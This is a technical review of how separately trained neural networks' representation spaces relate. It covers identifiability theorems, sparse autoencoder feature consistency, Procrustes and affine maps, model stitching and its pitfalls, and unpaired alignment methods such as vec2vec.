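No two separately trained models make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that even models with nearly equal predictions can have very different representations. They measured the difference in predictions between a model p and a second model p′ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log p(y | x) − log p′(y | x) over outputs y drawn from p. Standard training of p′ minimises this quantity, up to a constant, when the data come from p.

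Nielsen and colleagues' counterexample is an image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings, in which the images of each class cluster around that class's vector g(y). The clusters sit at different angles around a circle. A second model has the same clusters in a different order, so that "truck" might lie next to "horse" instead of "ship". In general, no linear map can undo this reordering. Yet both models give almost all the probability to the right class, and they differ only in how they divide the rest among the wrong ones. Lengthening the vectors g(y) makes both models more confident and leaves even less probability for the wrong classes. Increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the two models from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings never rose above 0.001.

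They found a similar reshuffling in two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the models' predictions were not close (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1). The models also had only two dimensions for ten classes, which forces the clusters into some order around a circle. This constraint may not apply to models with hundreds of dimensions.

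In the follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, showed which kind of closeness is enough. Subtract from each model's scores their average over all outputs, and let D² be the mean squared distance between the two models' resulting score vectors. This distance counts a difference in the score of a very unlikely token as much as one in the score of a likely token. It gives the guarantee

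mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's scores along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. A small KL divergence also limits D², but only through

D² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) × KL

where τ is a lower limit on the probability that either model gives to any output. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. In practice this guarantees nothing.

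Nielsen and colleagues demonstrated the consequences with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. They used generated pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes, such as a crest of a certain colour. The teacher's embeddings carried both the class and the attribute, but the students learned only from its class predictions. Students that minimised the KL divergence matched the teacher at naming classes (0.93 against 0.91). But a linear probe could read the attribute from their embeddings with an accuracy of only 0.06, compared with 0.92 for the teacher and 0.03 by chance. The probe's accuracy was 0.75 for students that matched the teacher's scores directly. A feature can thus be readable by a linear probe in one model and almost unreadable in another that does the same task equally well. The researchers have not yet repeated the experiment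 with language models.

Ordinary training minimises a KL-type loss, which doesn't guarantee similar embeddings, yet several studies find that the embeddings are similar. Something else in training must favour the shared solution. One candidate is network size. In the 2025 experiments on artificial data, networks with wider layers learned more similar representations. Their predictions were also more similar, by a measure that does limit how much embeddings can differ. Another candidate is the early phase of training, which may steer different runs towards the same solution.

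### Two observations of one scene

Linear identifiability applies to models that predict the same outputs from the same inputs. A vision model and a language model share neither inputs nor outputs, so it can't explain why their representations would agree, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, proved a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA is trained on pairs of inputs to give both inputs in a pair similar embeddings. The training also requires the embeddings to spread out, which stops the model from giving every input the same embedding.

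The theorem imagines a world with a finite number of scenes. One encoder sees each scene as a photograph and the other as a caption, and neither ever sees the other's inputs. It rests on four assumptions:

- No two scenes produce the same photograph or the same caption.
- Both encoders train on the same pairs of scenes, with the same frequencies.
- Both reach the best possible solution for unlimited data (the population optimum).
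- That solution is unique except for rotations.

Then the two encoders give every scene the same embedding, up to one rotation. The proof treats photographs and captions as different names for the same scenes. Once we replace each input with its scene, both encoders solve the same problem, so they must find the same solution.

The argument depends heavily on the last assumption, which Balestriero and LeCun proved for one type of JEPA. In this type, each of the k coordinates of the embedding has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates correlate. The encoder then learns the k distinctions between scenes on which the two members of a pair agree most. These are the leading eigenvectors of a table K that records how often each scene pairs with each other scene, and the eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … are the correlations between the two members. The solution is unique up to rotation if μₖ is strictly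 larger than μₖ₊₁, a condition called a spectral gap.

A small example shows why the gap matters. Take four equally common scenes: a running dog, a digging dog, a parked bus and a moving bus. Suppose a scene's partner is the same scene 60% of the time, the other scene of its kind 30% of the time, and each of the remaining two 5% of the time. The correlation between the members of a pair is then 0.8 for whether they show a dog or a bus, 0.3 for which dog scene they show, and 0.3 for which bus scene they show. With one dimension, both encoders learn to separate dogs from buses. With two, the other distinctions are equally correlated, so the image encoder may use its second dimension to tell the dog scenes apart while the text encoder uses its own to tell the bus scenes apart. No rotation can then align their embeddings. With three dimensions, both encoders learn all three distinctions and agree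 again.

In practice, the two encoders won't have exactly the same pairs. If their tables are K₁ and K₂, then after the best rotation

root-mean-square distance ≤ (2√2 / δ) · ‖K₁ − K₂‖

where δ is the spectral gap and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example with one dimension, δ is 0.5 and the bound is 5.7 times the difference between the tables. Two unrelated embeddings would be only √2 apart, so the bound is informative only if that difference is below 0.25. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of the bound. Distinctions with a large gap around them are the best protected, while those near the end of the list may not align at all.

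### Why next-token prediction aligns only partly

A real scene has many possible captions, and each adds something of its own, such as its wording. Two captions by different people share only the scene, so an encoder trained on such pairs gains nothing by representing wording. But many training methods pair two damaged copies of a single caption, with different words removed from each, and these copies share their wording too. If the wording survives the damage better than the k-th most stable distinction between scenes, the encoder will use at least one dimension for wording. An image encoder has nothing to match with wording, so each dimension used for it adds at least 2 to the mean squared distance, whatever the rotation.

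Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction has the same weakness, because it in effect pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two share an author and a style as well as a subject. Their theorem doesn't cover next-token training, so they present this as a prediction to test. Next-token training also determines the embedding only up to an invertible linear map, so even a perfect language model might need more than a rotation to match a vision model.

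They tested the prediction by training the same small text encoder in three ways on Flickr30k, a set of photographs with five human captions each. Training on pairs of different captions of the same photograph gave a mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score of 0.062 with a separately trained image encoder, compared with 0.047 for damaged copies of one caption and 0.042 for next-token prediction. Chance is 0.010. The next-token score rose only to 0.043 when the model read two captions of the same photograph in a row, so the benefit comes from how the training uses the pairs and not just from the extra information. The share of the embedding that the scene explains was 0.80 for caption pairs, 0.66 for damaged copies and 0.61 for next-token prediction.

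The largest test compared the vision model DINOv2 with encoders of 109 million parameters trained on the texts of 940 million web images. It used the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues.

| Text model | Mutual 10-nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|
| Paired texts, 109M parameters | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |
| Next-token prediction, 109M, same texts | 0.111 |
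| Damaged copies, 109M, same texts | 0.088 |

The paired encoder also needed far less data. It scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, about what the next-token model reached after 900 million. That is 42 times fewer samples, or 14 times fewer text tokens, since each paired sample contains three texts. The large next-token model may have reached this level earlier, because Balestriero and LeCun scored it only at the end of training.

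The comparison with the large language models is less clean than the one between training methods. Two of the three texts for each web image came from an automatic captioner whose vision component had learned from images together with text. In a smaller experiment that paired each original text with a machine-written paraphrase instead of captions, the score was 0.060 rather than 0.107. The 0.184 is also an average over three seeds that excludes a fourth, which used a different setting and scored 0.121. The average of all four, 0.168, is still above Qwen2.5-72B's score. The comparison with next-token prediction avoids the captioner problem because both models were trained on the same texts, including the captions.

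None of the experiments meets the theorem's assumptions exactly. DINOv2 learns from crops of single photographs, the kind of pairs that should waste dimensions. A test on video clips, which provide several frames and several captions of each scene, comes closer. The alignment score was 0.067 when both encoders trained on different observations of a clip, 0.059 when only the text encoder did, 0.043 when only the image encoder did and 0.039 when neither did. But DINOv2 agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on different frames (0.132). Both results fit the idea that models align when their training treats the same things as pairs.

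Even a score of 0.184 among 1,024 items mostly reflects broad categories. On Flickr30k, the correlation between image and text embeddings after the best rotation was 0.70 along the text encoder's main direction but only about 0.1 by the sixtieth. The theory predicts this drop for distinctions with small gaps, but noise in the weaker directions would produce the same pattern. Either way, these results provide little evidence that images and text share the many specific features that an SAE tries to find.

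### From a shared space to shared features

If two models met the conditions of one of these theorems, we could carry any direction from one space to the other, including random directions as well as the ones for "French" or "about animals". The theorems match the spaces as wholes and don't determine which directions count as features. A linear map also doesn't necessarily preserve angles. The matrix M in the first example leaves (1, 0) where it is and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1), so features along these two directions would be at right angles in one model and 45 degrees apart in the other.

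To single out particular directions, we need a further assumption about the features, usually sparsity, which means that only a few features are active on any one input. For example, if a two-dimensional space has two features and only one is active at a time, all the points lie on two lines, which are the directions of the features. If both features are always active with random, normally distributed strengths, the points form a cloud that many pairs of directions describe equally well.

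Suppose an embedding is h = Wz, where the columns of the dictionary W are the feature directions and z contains their strengths. When there are more features than dimensions, the exact condition for h to determine a sparse z uses the spark of W, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if at most m features are active at once and the spark is greater than 2m, only one such z can produce a given h. If two different z produced the same h, their difference would combine at most 2m columns to give zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m.

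In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, any two directions are independent but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee holds only for m = 1. It fails with two active features. Adding the two neighbours of a direction, each at strength 1, gives the same vector as that direction alone at strength 0.62, so the vector doesn't determine which features were active.

Sparsity would also connect the features of two models. If h′ = Ah, as linear identifiability implies, then h′ = (AW)z. The second model has the same feature strengths z on every input, and its feature directions are the first model's directions multiplied by A. Because A is invertible, it keeps independent directions independent, so the spark stays the same and z is also unique in the second space.

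This argument assumes W is known, but an SAE has to learn it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, also requires the strengths to vary enough across the data. For example, if "royal" and "female" were always active together at the same strength, an SAE could replace both with a single "queen" direction. When both conditions hold, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its directions. The number of features doesn't have to be known in advance. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that, under similar conditions, the data determine the smallest set of features that can explain them.

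Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, adapted these ideas to SAEs that reconstruct their inputs only approximately. Instead of the spark, they use a restricted isometry condition:

(1 − ε)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖z‖²

The condition means that any small group of features is nearly perpendicular. A large dictionary has far too many such groups to check, so the requirement covers only combinations of latents that occur in the data. If reconstruction error is also low, and there is enough data with sufficiently varied combinations, separate training runs learn nearly the same latents, up to order and sign. A rotation between two models preserves the condition, but a general linear map may not, because it can bring nearly perpendicular directions closer together.

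Nelson and colleagues also proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders sharing the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well and still activate different latents on the same inputs. Researchers who match latents by their decoder directions therefore need to check separately that the matched latents are active on the same inputs. Even latents that every training run finds may not be the units the model uses, and Nelson and colleagues consider this impossible to test without knowing the true features.

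## How is one model's space mapped onto another's with paired examples?

The identifiability theorems give conditions under which a rotation or a linear map connects two embedding spaces. To find that map for real models, researchers start from the same two matrices as for CKA. Each of the n rows of X is Model A's vector for one input, and it is paired with Model B's vector in the same row of Y. The paired inputs don't have to be identical. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) paired sentences with their translations to connect language models that had each learned a single language.

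Researchers then have to decide how much freedom to give the map.

### The best rotation

A Procrustes rotation is the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖², usually after subtracting each model's average vector. To find it, expand the square:

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so R appears only in the last term, and the best R is the one that makes this trace as large as possible. Now take the singular value decomposition of XᵀY:

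XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

Here U and V are orthogonal matrices, and Σ is diagonal with entries σ₁, σ₂, …, none of them negative. The trace becomes Σᵢ σᵢZᵢᵢ, where Z = VᵀRᵀU. Since Z is also orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity matrix. This gives the solution:

R = UVᵀ

The decomposition separates turning from stretching, and the solution keeps only the turning.

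For example, suppose that Model A represents a text about animals as (1, 0) and a French text as (0, 1), while Model B represents them as (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Leave out the averages for simplicity. X is then the identity matrix, so XᵀY equals Y. With semicolons between rows, it splits into

[1.2, 1.6; −0.8, 0.6] = [2, 0; 0, 1] × [0.6, 0.8; −0.8, 0.6]

U is the identity, the stretches are 2 and 1, and R is the last matrix, a rotation of about 53 degrees. R maps the French vector exactly to its counterpart. It maps the animal vector to (0.6, 0.8), which has the right direction but half the right length, because Model B represents animals twice as strongly as Model A does.

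A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so two features that are perpendicular in one model stay perpendicular after the mapping. With d dimensions, it takes d independent pairs to determine R completely. Both spaces need the same number of dimensions, but researchers can pad the narrower one with zeros. A rotation is still often enough for models that differ only in their seed. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Csiszárik and colleagues, who aligned the later layers of separately trained image networks as accurately with a rotation as with a general linear map.

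### Linear and affine maps

If we drop the requirement that the map be a rotation, ordinary least squares gives the best matrix:

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

An affine map also adds a constant vector b, so that a vector h becomes hW + b. In the example, W equals XᵀY and reproduces both of Model B's vectors exactly, including the doubled length. The two spaces can have different widths. The map keeps parallel differences parallel but doesn't preserve angles. If "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman" in one model, the two differences are still equal after mapping.

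As a result, the two directions of an SAE latent must be mapped differently. A direction v that writes a feature becomes vW. A direction r that reads a feature becomes W⁻¹r, so that the map's effect cancels and the reading h·r stays the same. The two rules agree for a rotation, but not for the earlier matrix that leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). Under that matrix, the first feature's writing direction is still (1, 0), but its reading direction becomes (1, −1), which correctly gives zero for the second feature. Moving both directions by the same rule would make the latent respond to the wrong inputs.

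At least d + 1 pairs are needed to determine an affine map from a d-dimensional space, and many more are needed before a good fit is evidence that the two spaces are related. Even if the two models' vectors are unrelated, least squares explains about d/n of the variance in the n pairs used for fitting, which is 0.51 with 512 dimensions and 1,000 pairs. On new pairs of normally distributed vectors, the same map would have an R² of about −1, far worse than guessing the mean, which would score about 0.

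Even when the correspondence between two spaces is real, a map that fits more closely isn't always more useful. Zhou and colleagues compared a rotation, an affine map and a small neural network. The more flexible maps brought vectors closer to their targets but were worse for retrieval, which depends on the angles that a rotation preserves.

When the models have different widths, a rotation isn't available in its simple form. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two affine maps at once, T↑ from the smaller model to the larger and T↓ back again. For a token with vectors a and b in the two models, the loss is

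‖T↑(a) − b‖² + ‖T↓(b) − a‖² + α‖T↓(T↑(a)) − a‖² + α‖T↑(T↓(b)) − b‖²

up to averaging over coordinates. The last two terms encourage each map to undo the other, and α sets their weight. The maps can't be perfect inverses. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so the image of the smaller space leaves 256 dimensions of the larger one out of reach.

### Stitching

Stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests a map by measuring how well the second model performs on the mapped features. The researcher runs an input through the early layers of Model A, applies the map, and passes the output to the remaining layers of Model B. In the standard version, researchers train only the map and keep both models frozen. If the combined model is as accurate as Model B on its own, they call the two layers compatible.

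The result depends on whether the map is trained to match the correct labels, Model B's outputs, or Model B's activations at the layer where the two models join. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that matching labels or outputs can be too forgiving, because the map may exploit irregularities in how Model B makes decisions. Matching activations can be too strict, because it also penalises errors along directions that the later layers ignore. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the stitched model to reproduce Model B's activations at every stage from the join to the next-to-last layer.

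Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to activations alone, then tested them on next-token prediction. On their own, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77. When the medium model continued from the small model's mapped activations, the loss was 3.08, about the same as the small model's, which suggests that little was lost in the mapping. The method worked less well for Gemma 2. When the 9-billion-parameter model continued from the 2-billion-parameter model's activations, the loss was 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.36 and 2.52), so the map lost information or put it in a form that the larger model couldn't fully use.

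### Similarities to shared anchors

Moschella and colleagues (2022) avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose k inputs as anchors, run them through both models, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor:

r(x) = (cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(aₖ)))

where f(x) is the model's vector for the input x and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors. Both models now describe x with k numbers in the same order, whatever their widths.

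The animal text and the French text from the example can serve as anchors. A third text, which is about animals and in French, has the vector (1, 1) in Model A and a similarity of 0.71 to each anchor. If Model B differed from Model A only by a rotation, these similarities would be the same. But Model B represents animals twice as strongly, so the third text's vector there is (0.4, 2.2), and its similarity is 0.89 to the animal text and 0.45 to the French text. Similarities to anchors are therefore preserved under rotation and overall scaling, but not under stretching along particular directions. Using fewer than d anchors also loses information, because different directions can then have the same similarities.

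| Method | What it keeps | Widths | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | Lengths and angles | Equal | d |
| Affine map | Parallel differences | Any | d + 1, in practice many more |
| Trained stitch | The second model's performance | Any | A training set |
| Anchors | Cosine similarities to the anchors | Any | One per anchor |

### One rotation between Pythia models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) is the most direct test of the simplest map on SAEs. It uses nine differently seeded versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model with six layers and 512 dimensions. McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one version and applied it to the activations of the other eight at seven points in the network. Mean explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across these points and was negative at all of the later ones. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation for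 each pair of models at each point and applied the same SAE to the rotated activations, which raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The failure without a rotation is expected because nothing in training gives the models common axes. The recovery with a rotation is more interesting, but the score only compares the SAE's output with its input, the rotated activation. It doesn't measure whether a token's rotated vector is close to the first model's vector for that token. An SAE that can reconstruct almost any input of roughly the right shape would score well even if those two vectors were far apart.

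McCann's control suggests that this may be happening. In a toy transformer with 104,000 parameters and 64 dimensions that checks sequences of brackets, rotation raised explained variance from below zero to between 0.976 and 0.990. But when McCann gave the SAE random noise, which contained no features and only matched the mean and covariance of the real activations, explained variance was still between 0.94 and 0.98. Most of the recovery in the toy model may therefore show only that the rotation lined up the directions of high variance. McCann reports no separate noise scores for Pythia. One way to test this in Pythia would be to rotate the principal axes of one model onto those of the other, in order of variance, without using any information about which token is which. If explained variance recovered almost as well, the recovery would be weak evidence of shared features.

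The activity of single latents is a better test because it depends on individual tokens. McCann ran the same text through two models, encoded both sets of activations with the same SAE, and correlated each latent's activity across tokens. On Pythia, the mean correlation at each point was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. After rotation, 15% to 51% of the latents at each point had a correlation above 0.5. So the rotation carries over information about features, but even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in a latent's activity. McCann attributes the rest to a smaller difference between the models that isn't a rotation.

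McCann does not describe holding out any data when fitting the rotation, but overfitting is probably not the main problem. The Pythia activations come from 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or 65,536 vectors per model. If McCann fitted the rotation on all or most of them, there were far more pairs than dimensions.

### Decoder directions that shouldn't match

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each model and compared their decoder directions without rotating them. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best match averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoders match while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

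This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the spaces differ by a random rotation. A decoder has to write in the coordinates of the model whose activations it reconstructs. If those coordinates are rotated at random, the decoder directions are too, and each of them is effectively a random direction from the other model's point of view. The highest cosine between a random direction and N others in d dimensions is on average no more than about

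√(2 ln N / d)

An SAE with eight latents per dimension has 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, which gives 0.18. If the two spaces are randomly rotated relative to each other, shared features can't explain a figure above 0.9.

A possible cause is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights and changed little during training, so their directions still resembled each other at the end. McCann doesn't report how the SAEs were initialised, and the figure remains unexplained. It is also surprisingly high compared with other work. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the starting weights of SAEs trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that just 30% of the latents in a large dictionary were shared.

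### Is the rotation random?

McCann's stronger claim is that the rotation between two models is a uniform random draw from all possible rotations. One piece of evidence is the distance ‖R − I‖ between the rotation and the identity matrix. It averaged 31.99 on Pythia, and a random rotation would give about √(2 × 512), or 32. But

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

so the distance depends only on the trace of R. Any rotation with a trace near zero passes this test, including one that turns every axis by exactly 90 degrees.

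McCann therefore also compared the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations and found no detectable difference. This rules out more alternatives, but the test can miss a relabelling of the axes. For example, a matrix that moves each axis to the next, and the last to the first, has eigenvalues spread evenly around the unit circle, and those of a random rotation are spread nearly evenly too. McCann checked for relabelling separately and found that R was no closer to a relabelling than a random matrix would be. All of these tests could still miss a weak tendency for certain axes to recur.

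de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found such a tendency. They gave 627 sentences to language models from six families. For each coordinate of one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate of another on some of the sentences and measured the correlation on the rest. Then they repeated the procedure after rotating one of the models at random. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference. Across 12 pairs that each included Pythia-160M, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The drop was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. Two versions of Pythia-160M from different seeds matched somewhat better, at 0.30, and showed a similar drop.

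The residual stream's axes are therefore not completely arbitrary, which fits the earlier evidence that the Adam training algorithm gives them a slightly special role. A fitted rotation is still necessary, because a correlation of 0.27 is far too low for matching features coordinate by coordinate.

### Steering vectors and checkpoints

McCann also tested transferring steering vectors without a rotation. For one Pythia model, McCann built vectors for sentiment, a choice between names and the size of numbers, each from the difference between the average activations on two sets of 20 sentences. When McCann added these vectors unchanged to other versions of the model, they shifted the output distribution 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model, measured by KL divergence.

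McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence has no sign, so it shows only that the vectors disturbed the other models more, not that they pushed sentiment or anything else in the opposite direction. In a randomly rotated space, we would expect a steering vector to point in an unrelated direction rather than backwards. The obvious next step is to rotate the vectors first, which McCann's post about the study, *Features of SAEs are universal*, presents as a prediction rather than a result.

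By contrast, some versions of the toy model shared the same frozen input and output weights. A steering vector for bracket depth, which the shared output weights read directly, worked almost equally well in other versions without any rotation. Sharing input and output weights can apparently keep some directions the same across versions while others rotate.

Another comparison used two checkpoints from a single Pythia run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. At layer 3, an SAE had an explained variance of 0.907 on the activations it was trained for, −0.86 when moved to the other checkpoint, and 0.73 when moved with a rotation. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, roughly half the 32 between seeds. By the formula above, the average cosine between an axis and its rotated counterpart was about 0.72, so the later space still resembled the earlier one. McCann calls this comparison the most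 dubious part of the work, since it covers one seed, one layer and one pair of checkpoints. The concern about matched covariance also applies here.

### When the map creates the agreement

A fitted map can make two models look compatible even when they have learned different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) demonstrated this with stitching in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, and one learned to use only the digit's shape while another learned to use only the colour. On images where each digit always had the same background colour, stitching the colour model into the shape model worked at every layer they tried, and the combination was more accurate than the shape model alone.

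The colour model might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on plain patches of colour. They connected this model to one trained only on grey digits, and trained the stitch to assign each colour to a digit. The combined model reached 100% accuracy on the colour patches, compared with 99% for the digit model on its own task.

They also replaced the first model with random noise. They drew one random vector for each class, scattered points around it, and trained a stitch from these points into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% at the two earliest layers, 97% at the next, and 100% at all later ones, compared with 76% for the intact network on real photographs.

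A classifier needs only well-separated clusters. If ten cluster centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten places, including the positions of the second model's ten classes. The map can also pair the classes wrongly. Smith and colleagues joined a digit classifier to itself with a stitch that made the second half label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The stitch worked especially well at later layers. Stitching accuracy fell when they increased the noise around the centres so that the clusters began to overlap.

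In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues reached high accuracy even when they stitched a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. They still took compatibility as a sign of similar information, reasoning that representations with the same uses must have something in common. Smith and colleagues later rejected this inference.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts that ordinary stitching can mislead, and attributes this to the method not considering what each model ignores. For example, a model that relies on colour gives the same output when the digit changes, while a model that relies on shape gives the same output when the colour changes. A test that accounts for these differences could tell the two models apart.

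The objection is strongest for maps trained on labels with few classes. Chen and colleagues trained their maps on activations, not next-token prediction, so the maps had no labels to fit. Language models also assign finely graded probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, which is harder to imitate by moving a few clusters. These are reasons to trust their result more than that of a stitched digit classifier, but an affine map between wide spaces is still flexible, and only controls can show how much of the agreement the map created.

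### Controls for a fitted map

Researchers usually test the map on pairs that weren't used to fit it. This detects a least-squares map that has only memorised noise, but it wouldn't have detected the problem with the stitches of Smith and colleagues, who also measured accuracy on test data, because a map that sends red to "0" works just as well on new red patches. To detect such a map, researchers have to hold out whole classes or concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of what bilingual training does to a model's representations, fits maps on some concepts and evaluates them on others.

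Researchers can also shuffle the pairs and refit the map, just as they shuffle pairs to calibrate similarity scores. When Zhou and colleagues paired each sentence with a random one instead of its translation, the average CKA at the last layer fell from 0.78 to 0.17. If the inputs fall into classes, it's better to shuffle whole classes, keeping each class's members together. If a map fits just as well when dogs and buses are swapped in one of the models, its fit doesn't show that the two models represent dogs similarly.

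*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests replacing the first model with an untrained network as a different control. An untrained network has learned no features, so the stitched model's accuracy must come from the stitch, the second model and the information that random layers pass on.

Finally, researchers can restrict the map, for example to a rotation, which can't send classes to arbitrary places because it preserves the distances between them. The restriction rules out less when there are few pairs and many dimensions. Random vectors of similar length are then nearly perpendicular to each other in both spaces, so a rotation can roughly align almost any pairing.

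A rotation can't correct for differences in feature strength, so it helps to compare it with a more flexible map. In *Double Trouble*, the effect of bilingual training on held-out concepts was 0.386 with a rotation and 0.580 with an affine map. The effect didn't shrink when the map had more freedom, so the rotation's constraints can't have produced it.

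## Can two spaces be matched without paired examples?

To fit a Procrustes rotation, researchers have to know which vector in one model corresponds to which vector in the other. If they have only a million unpaired vectors from each model, computed from different texts, they can compare only the shapes of the two clouds of points.

### What the shape of a cloud can reveal

The simplest statistics of a cloud are its mean and its covariance, which describes how far it spreads in each direction. If both clouds are long in some directions and short in others, one could match their longest axes, then their second longest, and so on. Whitening removes this clue by moving each cloud's mean to zero and rescaling the cloud so that its variance is 1 in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun point out that every rotation of a whitened cloud is also whitened, so means and covariances can't distinguish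 the right rotation from a wrong one.

The finer structure of the two clouds can sometimes determine the rotation between them. Suppose that in two dimensions, each model's texts form three tight clusters, with half the texts about sport, a third about cooking and a sixth about tax. After whitening, a cluster with a share p of the texts lies at a distance of √(1/p − 1) from the centre, so the three distances are 1, 1.41 and 2.24. The clusters form a triangle with no symmetry, so only one rotation (counting reflections as rotations) puts each of Model A's clusters on its counterpart in Model B. If each cluster held a third of the texts, the triangle would be equilateral and six rotations would fit equally well. If the clouds were normally distributed, every rotation would fit. Matching without pairs therefore works only if the two clouds are uneven in the same way.

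### Bilingual word embeddings

This problem first arose with word embeddings, which give each word a single vector. As Dar (2025) recounts in *mini-vec2vec*, Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that embeddings trained separately on different languages have similar shapes. They used a small dictionary of translations to learn a linear map between the embedding spaces.

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) learned a map between two languages' word vectors without a bilingual dictionary. They trained a network, called a discriminator, to distinguish mapped source-language vectors from real target-language ones, while training the map to make the two harder to distinguish. On several language pairs, the result matched or beat methods that used translations. But without translations, they had no bilingual data for choosing the best run.

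Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić later found that such methods can fail for distant languages or when the two languages' texts come from different domains, where the clouds may have different shapes. However, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *From Pairwise to Collective* that the search can fail even when a good linear map exists, so a failed search is only weak evidence that two spaces differ.

### vec2vec

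Whole texts are harder to match than words, because most words have a counterpart in another language, while two collections of texts may have no texts in common. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conjectured in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that embeddings can still be translated between networks with the same objective and kind of input, even if their data and architectures differ. They call this the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

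Their method, vec2vec, gives each model an input adapter, a small network that carries its embeddings into a shared latent space. A common network processes them there, and an output adapter carries them back out. To translate from Model A to Model B, a vector enters through A's adapter and leaves through B's. Training combines four goals:

- A vector that enters and leaves through the same model's adapters should come back unchanged.
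- Discriminators should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, or Model A's latent vectors from Model B's. This is the adversarial loss.
- A vector u translated to the other space and back should return to where it started, so ‖F₂(F₁(u)) − u‖² should be small, where F₁ and F₂ are the two translations. This is cycle consistency.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between pairs of embeddings.

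The last goal can catch errors that the discriminators and cycle consistency miss. For example, the translator might send texts about cooking to Model B's region for tax, and texts about tax to its region for cooking. If the two regions look alike, the discriminators can't detect the swap. Cycle consistency also holds, because the return trip swaps the topics back. The dot products reveal the error, since cooking should be closer to gardening than tax is. For one pair of models, removing any one of this goal, cycle consistency or the latent discriminators reduced retrieval accuracy from 91% to zero.

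Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two separate sets of a million passages and tested it on new ones. For each translated vector, they searched for the nearest of 8,192 real vectors in the target space. Across the 20 directions of translation between five text embedding models, the nearest vector belonged to the right text 82–100% of the time, and the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 to 0.92 to the true ones.

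Six of the 20 directions are weak evidence, because they connect GTE, E5 and Stella, which all have a BERT backbone. In these six, untranslated vectors already match the right text at least 99% of the time. In the other 14, untranslated vectors almost never match the right text, while vec2vec's accuracy is 82–100%. Another baseline used optimal transport, which looks for the way to match two sets of vectors with the smallest total mismatch. Jha and colleagues made the matching easier by using embeddings of the same texts from both models, but the baseline's accuracy was still zero in these 14 directions.

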